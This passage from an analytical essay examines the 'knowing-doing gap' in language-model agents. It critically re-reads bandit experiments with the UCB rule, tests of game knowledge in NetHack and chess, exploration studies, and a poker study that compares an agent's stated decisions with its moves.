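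The model appears to reach the right conclusion and then not act on it. Whether it does depends on what the researchers counted as a correct rationale, and on a sentence in the middle of each reply that they didn't score.

### The UCB rule

The rule was UCB, which gives each arm a score with two parts:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{r}_t(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_t(a)$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent has rarely pulled. It shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and slowly grows while the agent pulls others. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. At each step the agent pulls the arm with the highest score.

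In the earlier example with three arms, A, B and C first paid 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. An agent that only exploited stayed with B, although C was the best arm. An agent that uses UCB with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$ also chooses B after one pull of each arm, because the bonuses are equal. If B then pays 0.5, its average is 0.55 and its bonus falls from 1.48 to 1.18, while the bonuses of A and C rise to 1.67. The agent pulls A next, and if A pays 0.2, the agent returns to C on the sixth pull.

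The formula divides by zero for an arm that the agent has never pulled, so by convention that arm's score is infinite. UCB therefore pulls every arm once before it compares any averages. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists this as a separate first step in the algorithm. It also proves that regret under UCB grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pulls, whereas the regret of an agent stuck on B grows in proportion to that number.

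### How the test scores "knowing" and "doing"

Schmied and colleagues ran the model in 64 separate bandits for 50 steps each, a total of 3,200 decisions. They allowed it 2,048 tokens per reply instead of their usual 256, to leave room for the calculation. At each step they told it to write out the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score, approximating if necessary, and choose according to the scores. They used only the 27B model because the smaller Gemma 2 models, 2B and 9B, struggled to compute the scores and to mark them so a program could find them.

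To measure "knowing", the researchers extracted the scores from the rationale and compared them with the true scores, which they computed from the history. They counted the rationale as correct if the same button had the highest score in both lists, even if the scores themselves were wrong. The scores often were wrong, because the model had trouble with logarithms and square roots.

To measure "doing", they sorted the presses into three categories. A press was *optimal* if the button had the highest true score. It was *greedy* if the button had the highest score among those already tried but not the highest overall. They labeled all remaining presses *other*.

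Under these definitions, a press can count as greedy only while some button is still untried, because once the model has tried every button, the highest score among the tried buttons is also the highest overall. Every greedy press is therefore a case where UCB required a new button and the model pressed one it had already tried.

In those cases a correct rationale is also easy to produce, because the model only has to identify a button that is missing from the history and give it an infinite score. It can still pass if all its arithmetic is wrong.

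### The results

Schmied and colleagues put the share of correct rationales at 87% in their main text and 89% in an appendix, and the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 still has both figures. The results table in that version adds up to slightly more than either:

| Share of all decisions (%) | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
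| Rationale wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The six cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so each is a share of all 3,200 decisions. The main text wrongly presents 58% greedy and 21% optimal as shares of the decisions with correct rationales. Dividing by the 90.3% of decisions that had correct rationales gives 64% greedy, 24% optimal and 12% other. This explains the 64% in the introduction. Using 87% or 89% instead of 90% makes little difference, because the model still followed a correct rationale only about a quarter of the time.

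The decisions are far from independent, though. Greedy presses make up 65.3% of the total, or about 33 of the 50 steps in an average run. An agent that followed UCB in a room with ten buttons would have tried them all after ten steps. A model that ignores one button faces the same choice at each following step, and each refusal is counted separately. So the 58% partly measures how long the model stayed stuck, and a few neglected buttons could produce most of it.

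Some of the presses in the "other" column may also have been sensible. When several buttons are untried, they tie at infinity, and the published description of the scoring doesn't cover ties. If the program accepted only one of the tied buttons, a model that pressed another untried button got no credit.

The harness's random presses probably do not explain the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues counted them in an ordinary ten-button bandit and found none for the 27B model when it reasoned before acting.

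### One reply, recomputed

Schmied and colleagues print one reply to illustrate the gap. The history contains eleven presses, four of blue, seven of green and none of any other button. The model writes a standard version of the UCB formula, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$, and fills in the numbers. The table compares the model's figures with the correct ones.

| Button | Presses | Average, model | Average, correct | Score, model | Score, correct |
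|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Green | 7 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

The seven green rewards add up to 5.55, so their average is 0.79 rather than 0.92. The bonuses should be 1.09 for blue and 0.83 for green, but the model's scores imply 0.68 and 0.55. Correcting these errors shrinks green's lead over blue from 0.30 to 0.04, and blue overtakes green if the constant $\alpha$ is above about 1.6.

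None of this affects the scoring. The untried buttons come top in both lists, so the rationale counts as correct.

The model then writes that it will explore the other buttons later and that the green button has the highest UCB value, and it ends with ACTION=green. This is a greedy press after a correct rationale, so it counts toward the 58.1%.

But the model's stated decision and its executed action were both green. The mistake came one step earlier, when it labelled green the highest right after giving other buttons infinite scores. Similarly, if Anscombe's shopper writes "margarine" on his list because he misread the recipe, and then buys margarine, his mistake was in reading the recipe, not in shopping. The action view, the intention view and the judgement view can all agree that the model's reasoning reached a conclusion, although it was the wrong one.

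The remark about exploring later allows a more charitable reading. Perhaps the model meant only that green was the higher of the two buttons it had pressed, and planned to press green now and the untried ones later. That plan wouldn't be stupid, but UCB requires pressing the untried buttons first.

The harness leaves the rationale out of the next prompt, so the model has no record of its plan to explore later. Schmied and colleagues also generated this reply at temperature 0, where the model always writes the token it finds most probable, so a nearly identical prompt will tend to produce a nearly identical reply. Each reply could put exploration off for another fifty steps. Larry would be in a similar position if he decided at 11:45 to phone at noon but could remember only his actions and not his decisions.

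The model explains its choice only after writing ACTION=green, so the explanation can't have influenced the press. It writes that UCB gives green a higher value partly because green's average is based on more observations and so is more reliable. This is backwards, since more observations reduce the bonus. It also writes that the untried buttons are "highly prioritized for exploration" but that green's score is high enough to justify another try, although UCB always selects the button with the highest score. These errors cast doubt on the claim that the model "clearly knows how to solve the task". It can reproduce the formula and mark the untried buttons as infinite, but it misdescribes what the formula is for, rather like Aristotle's beginners, who can string together the phrases of a science they haven't yet learned.

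### What the totals cannot separate

One printed reply doesn't show what happened in the other 3,199. The totals don't show it either, because the scoring uses the list of values and the final action but ignores the sentence between them.

Suppose yellow is untried. The model might give yellow an infinite score, write that green is highest, and press green, as in the printed reply. It might write that yellow is highest and that it will press yellow, then press green. Or it might write that yellow is highest but that it would rather collect a reliable reward this time, and press green. All three count as a correct rationale followed by a greedy action, but the model fails to carry out its decision only in the second case.

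In 68.7% of all decisions, the model gave a correct rationale and then chose an arm that wasn't optimal. That is an upper limit on how often it reached the right decision and failed to execute it, and the true figure could be close to zero. Measuring the true figure would require scoring the stated decision separately, as a later experiment with a poker simulator does.

About 85% of the presses that went against a correct rationale landed on the best button tried so far. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that the model usually decided correctly and then slipped while writing the last few characters, because such mistakes should be more scattered. A preference for buttons that have already given rewards would explain the pattern better, though it could act on either the decision or the action string.

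Schmied and colleagues also tried stronger instructions, telling the model to prioritise untried actions and adding hints that an action with an infinite score is strictly better than any other and should always come first. They report that the findings "remained similar", but give no numbers. The hints resemble the extra premise that the firefighter gives the guest, and the similar findings make it less likely that the model merely needed to be told what infinity means. But the guest concludes that she should leave, whereas the model in the printed reply never concludes that it should press a new button. Nobody has reported how often it reached that conclusion under the stronger instructions.

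Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, also found that telling models to explore was not enough. Their models had to choose which other model to consult and were told to balance exploration and exploitation. The models often did worse than random choice, while a program that applied a version of UCB to the same information did substantially better. But the program made the whole choice itself, so the comparison can't show whether the models went wrong in weighing the options or in acting on the result.

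*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives a more specific diagnosis, based on tests of models that choose experiments. Reasoning models' stated intentions to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their chosen experiments were, but the correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The paper calls this an "intention-ability gap" rather than an "intention-action gap", meaning that the models tried to explore but didn't know how.

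### Greediness and frequency bias

The models also prefer familiar buttons when the prompt doesn't mention UCB. Schmied and colleagues ran the same kind of bandit with only the goal of maximising reward, and recorded what fraction of the buttons each model tried. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the larger models tried only 45%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps, and extending the runs to 100 steps made no difference. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed the same plateau.

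The labels affected how many arms the model tried. When the arms had numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the arms when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty. The bandits were otherwise the same kind of problem, so part of the difference must come from how the model handles the labels. Perhaps a missing number in a sequence is easier to notice than a missing colour.

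Greediness here means favouring the button with the best average reward so far. In the UCB test, it meant favouring the tried button with the highest UCB score. These can be different buttons, because one with a slightly lower average may have a larger bonus, but in the printed reply green had both the best average and the highest score among the tried buttons.

It was also the button the model had pressed most often, so the model may simply have been copying the most common word in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues tested this separately and called it frequency bias. They built short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 more times, and measured which button each model chose next. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though by their definition another button had given a higher reward, and it became more certain as the repetitions increased.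 The 27B model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became less certain with repetition, but it behaved greedily instead. Copying therefore poorly explains the 27B model's presses in the UCB test, though it might explain much of what a smaller model would do there.

One simple explanation is that the history of rewards biases the 27B model towards the best button it has tried, with or without a UCB calculation, and the calculation has too little influence to overcome that bias. If that is right, the rationale had little effect on the choice, and calling its contents "knowledge that the model failed to act on" overstates its role. The experiment can't confirm this, because it has no matching run that shows which buttons the 27B model would have pressed at the same points without the calculation.

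### Remedies

Schmied and colleagues mainly tested reinforcement learning. The model writes a rationale and an action, the harness presses the button, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded replies more probable. The adjustment applies to every token in the reply, so it reinforces the reasoning as well as the action. A reply with no valid action receives a five-point penalty, and another term in the objective limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

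They trained the 2B and 9B models for 30,000 updates and tested them on bandits kept out of training. Regret fell in most comparisons. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, although it had dropped after the first 10,000 updates. Frequency bias also weakened. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the 2B model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still chose that button often when there were many repetitions. In one comparison the 9B model did worse after training. They suggest this was because it explored more and fifty steps were too few for it to benefit.

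They conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their results support this only indirectly. They measured the gap in the 27B model but trained only the smaller models, which they had found unable to take the test. The trained models had lower regret and explored more, which could be because the gap had narrowed, or because the models had merely become less greedy, regardless of what they wrote in their rationales.

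The other remedies are easier to interpret:

- **Trying every arm first.** The harness makes the agent press each button once before it chooses for itself. This simple change gave the biggest improvement, and Schmied and colleagues report in their preprint that the 27B model then came close to UCB.
- **An exploration bonus.** During training, the model earns one extra point for pressing a button it hasn't yet tried in that run. This raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, and regret fell further than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
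- **Imitating UCB.** They trained the model on 32,000 runs played by the UCB algorithm, and it reached a regret comparable to UCB's.
- **A longer thinking budget.** Doubling the limit on each reply from 256 to 512 tokens during training brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Limits of 16 or 64 tokens left it with rationales too short to help.

The result of trying every arm first is the most informative about where the failure occurs. Trying every arm first removes exactly the situations that count as greedy in the UCB test, and the model does well in the rest. If the model had a general inability to turn decisions into actions, it would have kept making mistakes after every arm had been tried.

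Imitation worked equally well with and without written reasoning. In one version the training data contained a UCB calculation before each action, and in the other it contained only strings such as ACTION=yellow. A model can evidently learn to act as the rule requires without reciting it, which is close to what Ryle held about chess players. Unlike Gemma's own rationales, the sample rationale leaves the scores of untried buttons undefined, states that not every action has been selected yet, and picks the next one. It uses an explicit instruction instead of the comparison with infinity that Gemma got wrong.

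Without written reasoning, the 2B model trained by reinforcement learning barely matched the untrained model that was allowed to reason. Schmied and colleagues also tried making a tenth of the presses random, which helped only slightly. Asking the model to correct its first answer and combining sixteen answers had mixed results. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, reinforcement learning raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. It again did much worse when the prompt didn't list its options: without the list of legal moves, its result against the random opponent fell to 0.45.

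Training can lower a model's average regret while strengthening the habit that Schmied and colleagues blamed for the gap. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. One of the rewards was 1 for matching UCB's choice and 0 otherwise. The trained models reached about the same regret as UCB, even in runs six times longer than those in training, but they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon exploration early and fail badly. Models rewarded for copying UCB often beat it on average by exploring less than it does.

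### The *PaperGuide* repeat

Schmied and colleagues tested no frontier model, and Gemma 2 27B was already far behind the best models when they published their preprint in April 2025. They expected larger models to behave similarly but left testing this to future work. The closest repeat of their UCB test, in *PaperGuide*, used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The repeat also used 64 bandits of 50 steps, but with three arms, and the prompt supplied the UCB formula. Qwen identified the best arm on 13.7% of steps and pulled it on 41.6% of those. *PaperGuide* compares this with a version of the model trained to read scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. That version identified the best arm on 16.5% of steps and pulled it on 50.3% of those. The training did not involve bandits, so any improvement would have to come from a general habit of following a plan.

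A model that named one of the three arms at random would be right about a third of the time, so 13.7% is much worse than guessing. This suggests that many replies contained no usable scores, or that the model kept making the same mistake. A model that pressed at random would also match a correct rationale about a third of the time, so acting on 41.6% of correct rationales is only modest evidence that the reasoning guided the action at all.

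Gemma's score of about 90% for "knowing" probably comes largely from the untried buttons. With three arms, an agent can run out of untried ones after three pulls, and from then on it has to get the arithmetic roughly right. The prompt in *PaperGuide* also describes the exploration constant only as a positive coefficient, without giving its value. In Gemma's printed history, that value determines whether blue or green ranks higher. A model that calculated correctly with a different constant could name the "wrong" arm, press it, and be scored as failing at both knowing and doing.

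## Bandits and games in which no rule is given

Gemma 2 27B had instructions to follow UCB, so anyone with the history could work out which button it should have pressed. Most tests of agents give the model a goal and leave it to work out how to reach it. If the model then plays badly, it may have known what to do and not done it, like Larry with the phone in his hand. Or it may never have known, like a man who wants dinner at a restaurant but doesn't know it takes bookings. That man hasn't violated the instrumental principle, because he doesn't believe he needs to book.

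### Asking models about NetHack

Paglieri and colleagues tested what models knew about NetHack, one of the six games in BALROG, separately from how they played it. They asked seven models five questions about the game, including what happens when a player climbs the stairs on the first level (the player leaves the dungeon and the game ends). They graded by hand whether each answer was accurate and whether the model recognised that the move was a bad idea. Then they checked whether the same model avoided the move when it played.

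Two of the situations, praying to an angry god and making a monster invisible, hardly ever came up in play. Counting partly correct answers as knowledge, the results for the other three are:

| Danger | Knew, avoided it | Knew, did it anyway | Didn't know, did it | Didn't know, avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Eating too much | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Climbing the first stairs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

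Eating rotten food fits the idea of a knowing-doing gap well, but leaving the dungeon by the stairs mostly doesn't. Paglieri and colleagues write that models often leave even though they correctly describe the consequences when asked. Yet of the six models that left, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B had recognised that leaving was a bad idea. Llama 3.1 70B knew the premise, that the stairs would end the game, but didn't conclude that a player should avoid them. Every model that knew overeating was dangerous avoided it.

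Even the rotten food example is ambiguous, because the question describes the food as rotten, whereas NetHack doesn't label old corpses and a player has to remember when the monster died. The agents could see only their last sixteen observations, so an agent could know that rotten food is dangerous without knowing that this corpse is rotten. Similarly, Aristotle's man may know that dry food is good for him but not that the food in front of him is dry.

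The models could also explain their answers to the questions, but had to reply with only an action when they played. Some of the gap may come from that difference, as with Dana's waiting times. The one model that reasoned at length before acting, o1-preview, got furthest in NetHack, though its average progress was under 2%.

### Giving models the means

Another approach is to supply the knowledge and see whether play improves. Ruoss and colleagues put up to 512 complete expert games into the prompt. The models lost nearly every chess game to a weakened version of the Stockfish engine, and more demonstrations didn't help. Ruoss and colleagues say the models have expert knowledge of chess, but they did not quiz the models to check.

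In a control test, all the models except o1-mini did well at replaying a game that was already in the prompt. So most could find a demonstrated move and write it in the right format, but they couldn't find a good move in a new position. Similarly, someone can know a lot about chess openings without seeing which move wins in a particular position. If the models lacked this second kind of knowledge, they lost because they didn't know the means to win.

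In the Atari shooting game Phoenix, no model beat random play. The models tended to repeat their last action, but holding down the fire button fires only one shot. The prompt didn't explain the rules or show the score, so the models had to work out from demonstrations that they should release the button to fire again. Their poor play looks more like ignorance than a failure to act on what they knew.

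The best of the 2024 models tested in BALROG solved 44% of the puzzles in a simplified version of the game Baba Is You. Newer models play much better. Quesma (2026), a company that tests models on the original game, found in August that several models cleared all eight opening levels at the first attempt.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests agents on a more obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers. Each agent plays repeatedly, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that a written strategy guide helped three models complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. An experienced human had completed 20. Scores rose by more when Epoch AI later wrote a guide with a specific deck of cards and step-by-step instructions. Some of the apparent knowing-doing gap with the first guide must therefore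 have come from the guide itself, which gave good advice but left the agents too much to work out.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page now reports that frontier models have averaged above the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, so it evidently learned from practice. These results don't separately measure what a model knows before each move.

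### Why a list of button presses is not enough

Bandits are simpler than games, but the same problem arises. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Each run lasted 100 presses, and the researchers looked for runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the last 50.

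With a plain prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in five runs out of ten. Three changes did not help on their own. It failed in seven runs with a hint about the need to explore, in six when a program summarised the history as an average for each button, and in five when it could reason in writing. With all three changes together and no randomness in its output, it never failed. No other combination of the 32 prompt designs and three models succeeded. Some avoided the failure, but only by pressing all the buttons about equally often, without settling on the good one.

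The same prompt without the summary didn't work, so GPT-4 may have been unable to keep track of the averages. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured which buttons the models pressed, not what they believed about them, so several explanations remain possible.

Suppose button A always pays 0.5. Button B is untried and pays the same amount every time, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. The first press of B is worth 0.35 on average, which is less than A pays. But the agent can then stay with B if it pays 0.6 and return to A if it pays 0.1, so each later press is worth 0.55 on average. B is therefore worth trying if more than four presses are left. With twenty left, trying B brings in 10.8 on average, compared with 10 for staying with A.

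Suppose an agent presses A all twenty times. It may not know that B could pay 0.6, or it may have misread the history and believe it has already tried B. It may know all the facts and prefer a certain 10 to a gamble between 9.6 and 12, which is reasonable, although the prompt asked for something else. It may look only one press ahead, where 0.5 beats 0.35. Or it may have worked out that it should press B and still pressed A. Only the last case is a knowing-doing gap, but all five produce the same record.

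*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the short horizon well. Its agent, usually running on Llama 3.1 8B, answers questions by moving step by step through a network of facts that is guaranteed to contain the answer. Choosing the most promising next step often led the agent into "myopic traps", which look good immediately but lead nowhere. When the researchers forced a correct first step, this method did as well as one that simulated later steps before choosing. The agent had all the information it needed but hadn't used it to work out where each step led, so it hadn't reached a correct conclusion that its actions could contradict. But the researchers built the rule for choosing steps into the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how short-sighted a model is when it chooses for itself.

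More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated how strongly models and people favour uncertain arms. They found that reasoning models explored about as much as people in a simple two-armed bandit, but less effectively in a four-armed one whose rewards drifted. To get these estimates, they assumed that every player had an ideal learner's beliefs. If a model had lost track of the rewards, the estimates could wrongly show it as disliking uncertainty.

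### Testing the parts separately

Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, come closer to measuring knowledge. They show a model the full history of a five-armed bandit and ask it to choose the arm with the highest average so far. Exploring has no benefit in this task, so a wrong answer suggests the model can't tell which arm has done best.

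GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the history was long or the best two arms were close. Harris and Slivkins think this partly explains why the same models did badly in the earlier bandit tasks, and their explanation fits the finding that GPT-4 needed a summary. GPT-5-mini got every puzzle right. If a model this good at reading the history still neglected a promising arm, losing track of the averages would not be a plausible explanation.

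This is true only of simple bandits. When the best arm also depended on other information, such as numbers on a screen, the models did worse as the puzzles grew. In a version with written descriptions of a room, GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, which was right only about 70% of the time.

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration by having models suggest a few options from a very large set, such as possible titles for a scientific abstract. A standard bandit algorithm then decided which suggestions to try. The models made good suggestions, but this doesn't show whether they would have decided to try something new themselves.

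In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) have the model choose its own evidence. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one, and only that final answer counts.

This lets Guiomar and colleagues score two kinds of loss. Inference loss is how much worse the player's answers are than the best its evidence would support. Sampling loss is how much success the player loses by gathering worse evidence than an ideal player would. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as the 46 human participants, but every model gathered evidence less well.

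A preference for safe reward can't explain the poor sampling, because no press earns a reward. A short horizon can't easily explain it either, because the best strategy, however many presses the agent gets, is to press the available button that seems most likely to be the biased one. An agent that treated every press as its last would do the same.

That leaves ignorance and a knowing-doing gap as possible explanations. The final answer separately measures what the model learned from its evidence, but it comes too late to show what the model believed at each press. It also doesn't show whether the model knew the best way to sample, which isn't obvious because spreading the presses evenly also seems sensible. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning for the presses than for its final answers. That makes it more likely that models fail to find the best strategy than that they find it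 and ignore it, but nobody asked the models whether they knew it.

### Names, noise and missing options

A model can also explore well in one bandit and hardly at all in another that is mathematically identical. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the arms' names. They scaled regret so that always choosing the best arm gives 0 and always choosing the worst gives 1.

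With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as arm names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, almost the same as UCB's 0.15. Its regret fell to 0.00 when the arms were correctly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and rose to 0.79 when the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was harder to mislead in this version, with regret rising from 0.13 to 0.27. But when it had to recommend clothes and the names drew on general knowledge, its regret rose from 0.07 to 0.56.

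Austin and colleagues didn't measure beliefs separately, but Qwen3-32B's behavior with the random names shows that it can explore. With the misleading names, it probably chose "Highest" because it believed that arm was the best. A payout of 25 wouldn't correct the mistake, because it doesn't reveal that another arm pays 75. In a related test, Qwen3-32B switched arms much more often after a negative first reward than after a positive one, as if any positive number were good enough. Telling the models that names could mislead them increased exploration only slightly, while adding an instruction to explore had a large effect.

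In *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a program controls exploration. The model lists several possible actions, and the program scores them using the probabilities the model assigns to their wording. The program picks almost at random early in the run and increasingly favours the highest-scoring action later.

Without this help and with no randomness in its output, Llama 3.1 8B chose the best arm on 10% of presses, averaged over twenty runs of 500 presses. In 90% of the runs, it never chose that arm in the second half. Both figures would fit a model that settled on one arm at the start of each run and happened to pick the best one in two runs out of twenty. Gurjar and colleagues did not separately measure what the model knew, but the simplest explanation is that it knew nothing about an arm it had never tried. With DORA, it chose the best arm on 70% of presses.

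Making the model's output much more random raised the figure to 68%, almost as high. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) uses two-armed bandits to argue that added randomness changes how behaviour looks but not the underlying strategy. That may be right, but even accidental presses give a model information about the other arms.

Training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore simulated environments before giving them a task. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share of important places, objects and situations it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. The model had no task reward to lose by exploring, so the drop looks like a habit left over from training. The experiment did not test whether the model knew that exploring further would help.

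Other studies from 2026 also find that models have trouble deciding when to explore. In January, *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs beat models on several search tasks, however many tries the models had. In October, Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five models that had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt. The models had to find the best candidate, such as a protein variant, using a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements.

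Three of the models used most of their measurements to retest candidates. Another often relied on a single reading, which might have been lucky. On the artificial data, every model made a worse final choice than a basic program did.

Karim and Keon tried giving the models a list of untried candidates, though they did not ask them which measurement would be most useful. With the list, the models that had been retesting too much did so less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data. So at least part of their trouble was that they couldn't think of anything new worth testing. By contrast, the model in Harris and Slivkins's study made good suggestions when proposing options was its only job.

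## A poker simulator that separates the stated decision from the move

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) uses poker to score an agent's stated decision separately. Schmied and colleagues didn't score Gemma's stated decisions in the bandit test. Wang's agents nearly always made the move they had stated. Most of the errors Wang could classify came earlier, when an agent drew a decision from its own figures.

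### The table and the rule

Wang's program runs Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Four agents play, all running on the same model but with different instructions. Each agent starts every hand with 10,000 chips, so losses don't carry over.

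The program compares equity with pot odds at each decision. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if nobody else folds, and the program estimates it by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call. If the pot holds 30 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/40, or 0.25. A hand with an equity of 0.25 wins back 10 of those 40 chips on average, so calling breaks even. Wang's reference rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

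The rule gives a reference action for every decision, though not necessarily the best one. Wang uses it as a fixed standard because ideal play among several players is too hard to compute. In the common situation where nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 0.05, though real players often check such hands (stay in without betting).

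### From the stated decision to the move

One of the four agents had to think step by step, write its choice on a line beginning "DECISION:", and give its move on the last line in a format the program could read. Wang compared the two lines. For contrast, Wang tried to find the decision by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and taking the last match.

| Model | Hands | Decisions | Mismatch, decision line | Mismatch, phrase search |
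|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 387 | 0.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 200 | 441 | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 50 | 89 | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The decision lines differed from the moves in about nine of more than 900 decisions. The phrase search suggests a large gap, mainly because it is a poor way to find a decision. When a reply mentioned two moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger," the search often picked the wrong one. It found no decision in 24% to 56% of the replies, depending on the model.

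An earlier poker study couldn't separate the two steps either. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge, on a scale from 0 to 2, whether an agent's reasoning implied its final action, and they reported a knowing-doing gap. If an agent's figures favour a raise, but it writes that it will call and then calls, the judge could give it 0 for going against its figures or 2 for doing what it said.

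Wang's mismatch rate is convincing, but the test is easy. The decision line comes just before the move, so to produce a mismatch the model would have to write, say, "call" and then "raise" a few words later. The low rate also doesn't prove that the written decision produced the move, since a model may settle on its move before it writes either line. Still, the low rate makes it less likely that Gemma usually decided correctly and then wrote the wrong move.

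### From the reasoning to the stated decision

To check the earlier step, Wang ran Claude Haiku 4.5 for another 50 hands and had it write its equity, pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines. In one reply, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. With 10 chips to call and 30 in the pot, calling would gain 0.42 × 40 − 10 = 6.8 chips on average, so the agent correctly described calling as profitable. But the rule was to raise when equity is above 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, which 0.42 is well above. The agent calculated the 0.30 correctly, but wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and decided to call.

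The move matched this decision, so the agent carried out a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. The rule already includes a margin of 0.05, and the agent in effect applied a second one. As with Gemma's printed reply, this case poses no special difficulty for the action view, because the agent acted on the conclusion it reached.

Over 791 decisions, the agent matched the reference action 60.6% of the time, so it made about 310 errors. Of the errors that Wang could interpret, 65% were misapplications of the rule, 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate, and 16% were close to the threshold. So the agent misapplied the rule in at most about 200 decisions, or a quarter of the total. In 97% of these misapplications, the rule required a raise and the agent did something more passive. Its stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.22 on average. Wang argues that poor arithmetic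 would have produced errors in both directions, and concludes that cautious phrases such as "a weak hand" were overriding the rule.

That seems right about the arithmetic, but the agent may not have accepted the rule. Its instructions specified the exact wording of the rule line, so it would have written the rule whether or not it meant to play by it, much as Aristotle's actor speaks his lines. Some of the supposed misapplications may also have been sensible poker. Against three opponents, an average hand has an equity of 0.25, so checking it for free breaks the rule by 0.20, close to the average of 0.22. Wang's totals don't show how many of the errors were free checks. The printed reply is better evidence of a bad inference, because in it the agent reasons incorrectly from the rule.

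Wang also concludes that the agents knew the rule but had trouble applying it, because putting a rule in the instructions didn't help. With the rule added, Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions, Flash-Lite in 49.3% and DeepSeek in 50.7%, and this was not the best of the four sets of instructions for any of them. But this version of the rule said to "call or raise" whenever equity was above the pot odds, so an agent could follow it by calling and still be marked wrong. The agents also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It is fairer to compare Haiku's 60.6% with the full rule and a written calculation to its 61.0% when it reasoned step by step without a rule. These results come from separate runs, but they show no benefit from stating the rule.

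### When the decision takes many steps

A poker agent can carry out its decision by writing one more line, but an agent that decides to heat a tomato and throw it away has to find the tomato, pick it up, microwave it and take it to the bin. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for tasks like this and then carry out the plans one action at a time, with the plan still in the prompt. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent's actions matched all the plan's checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between.

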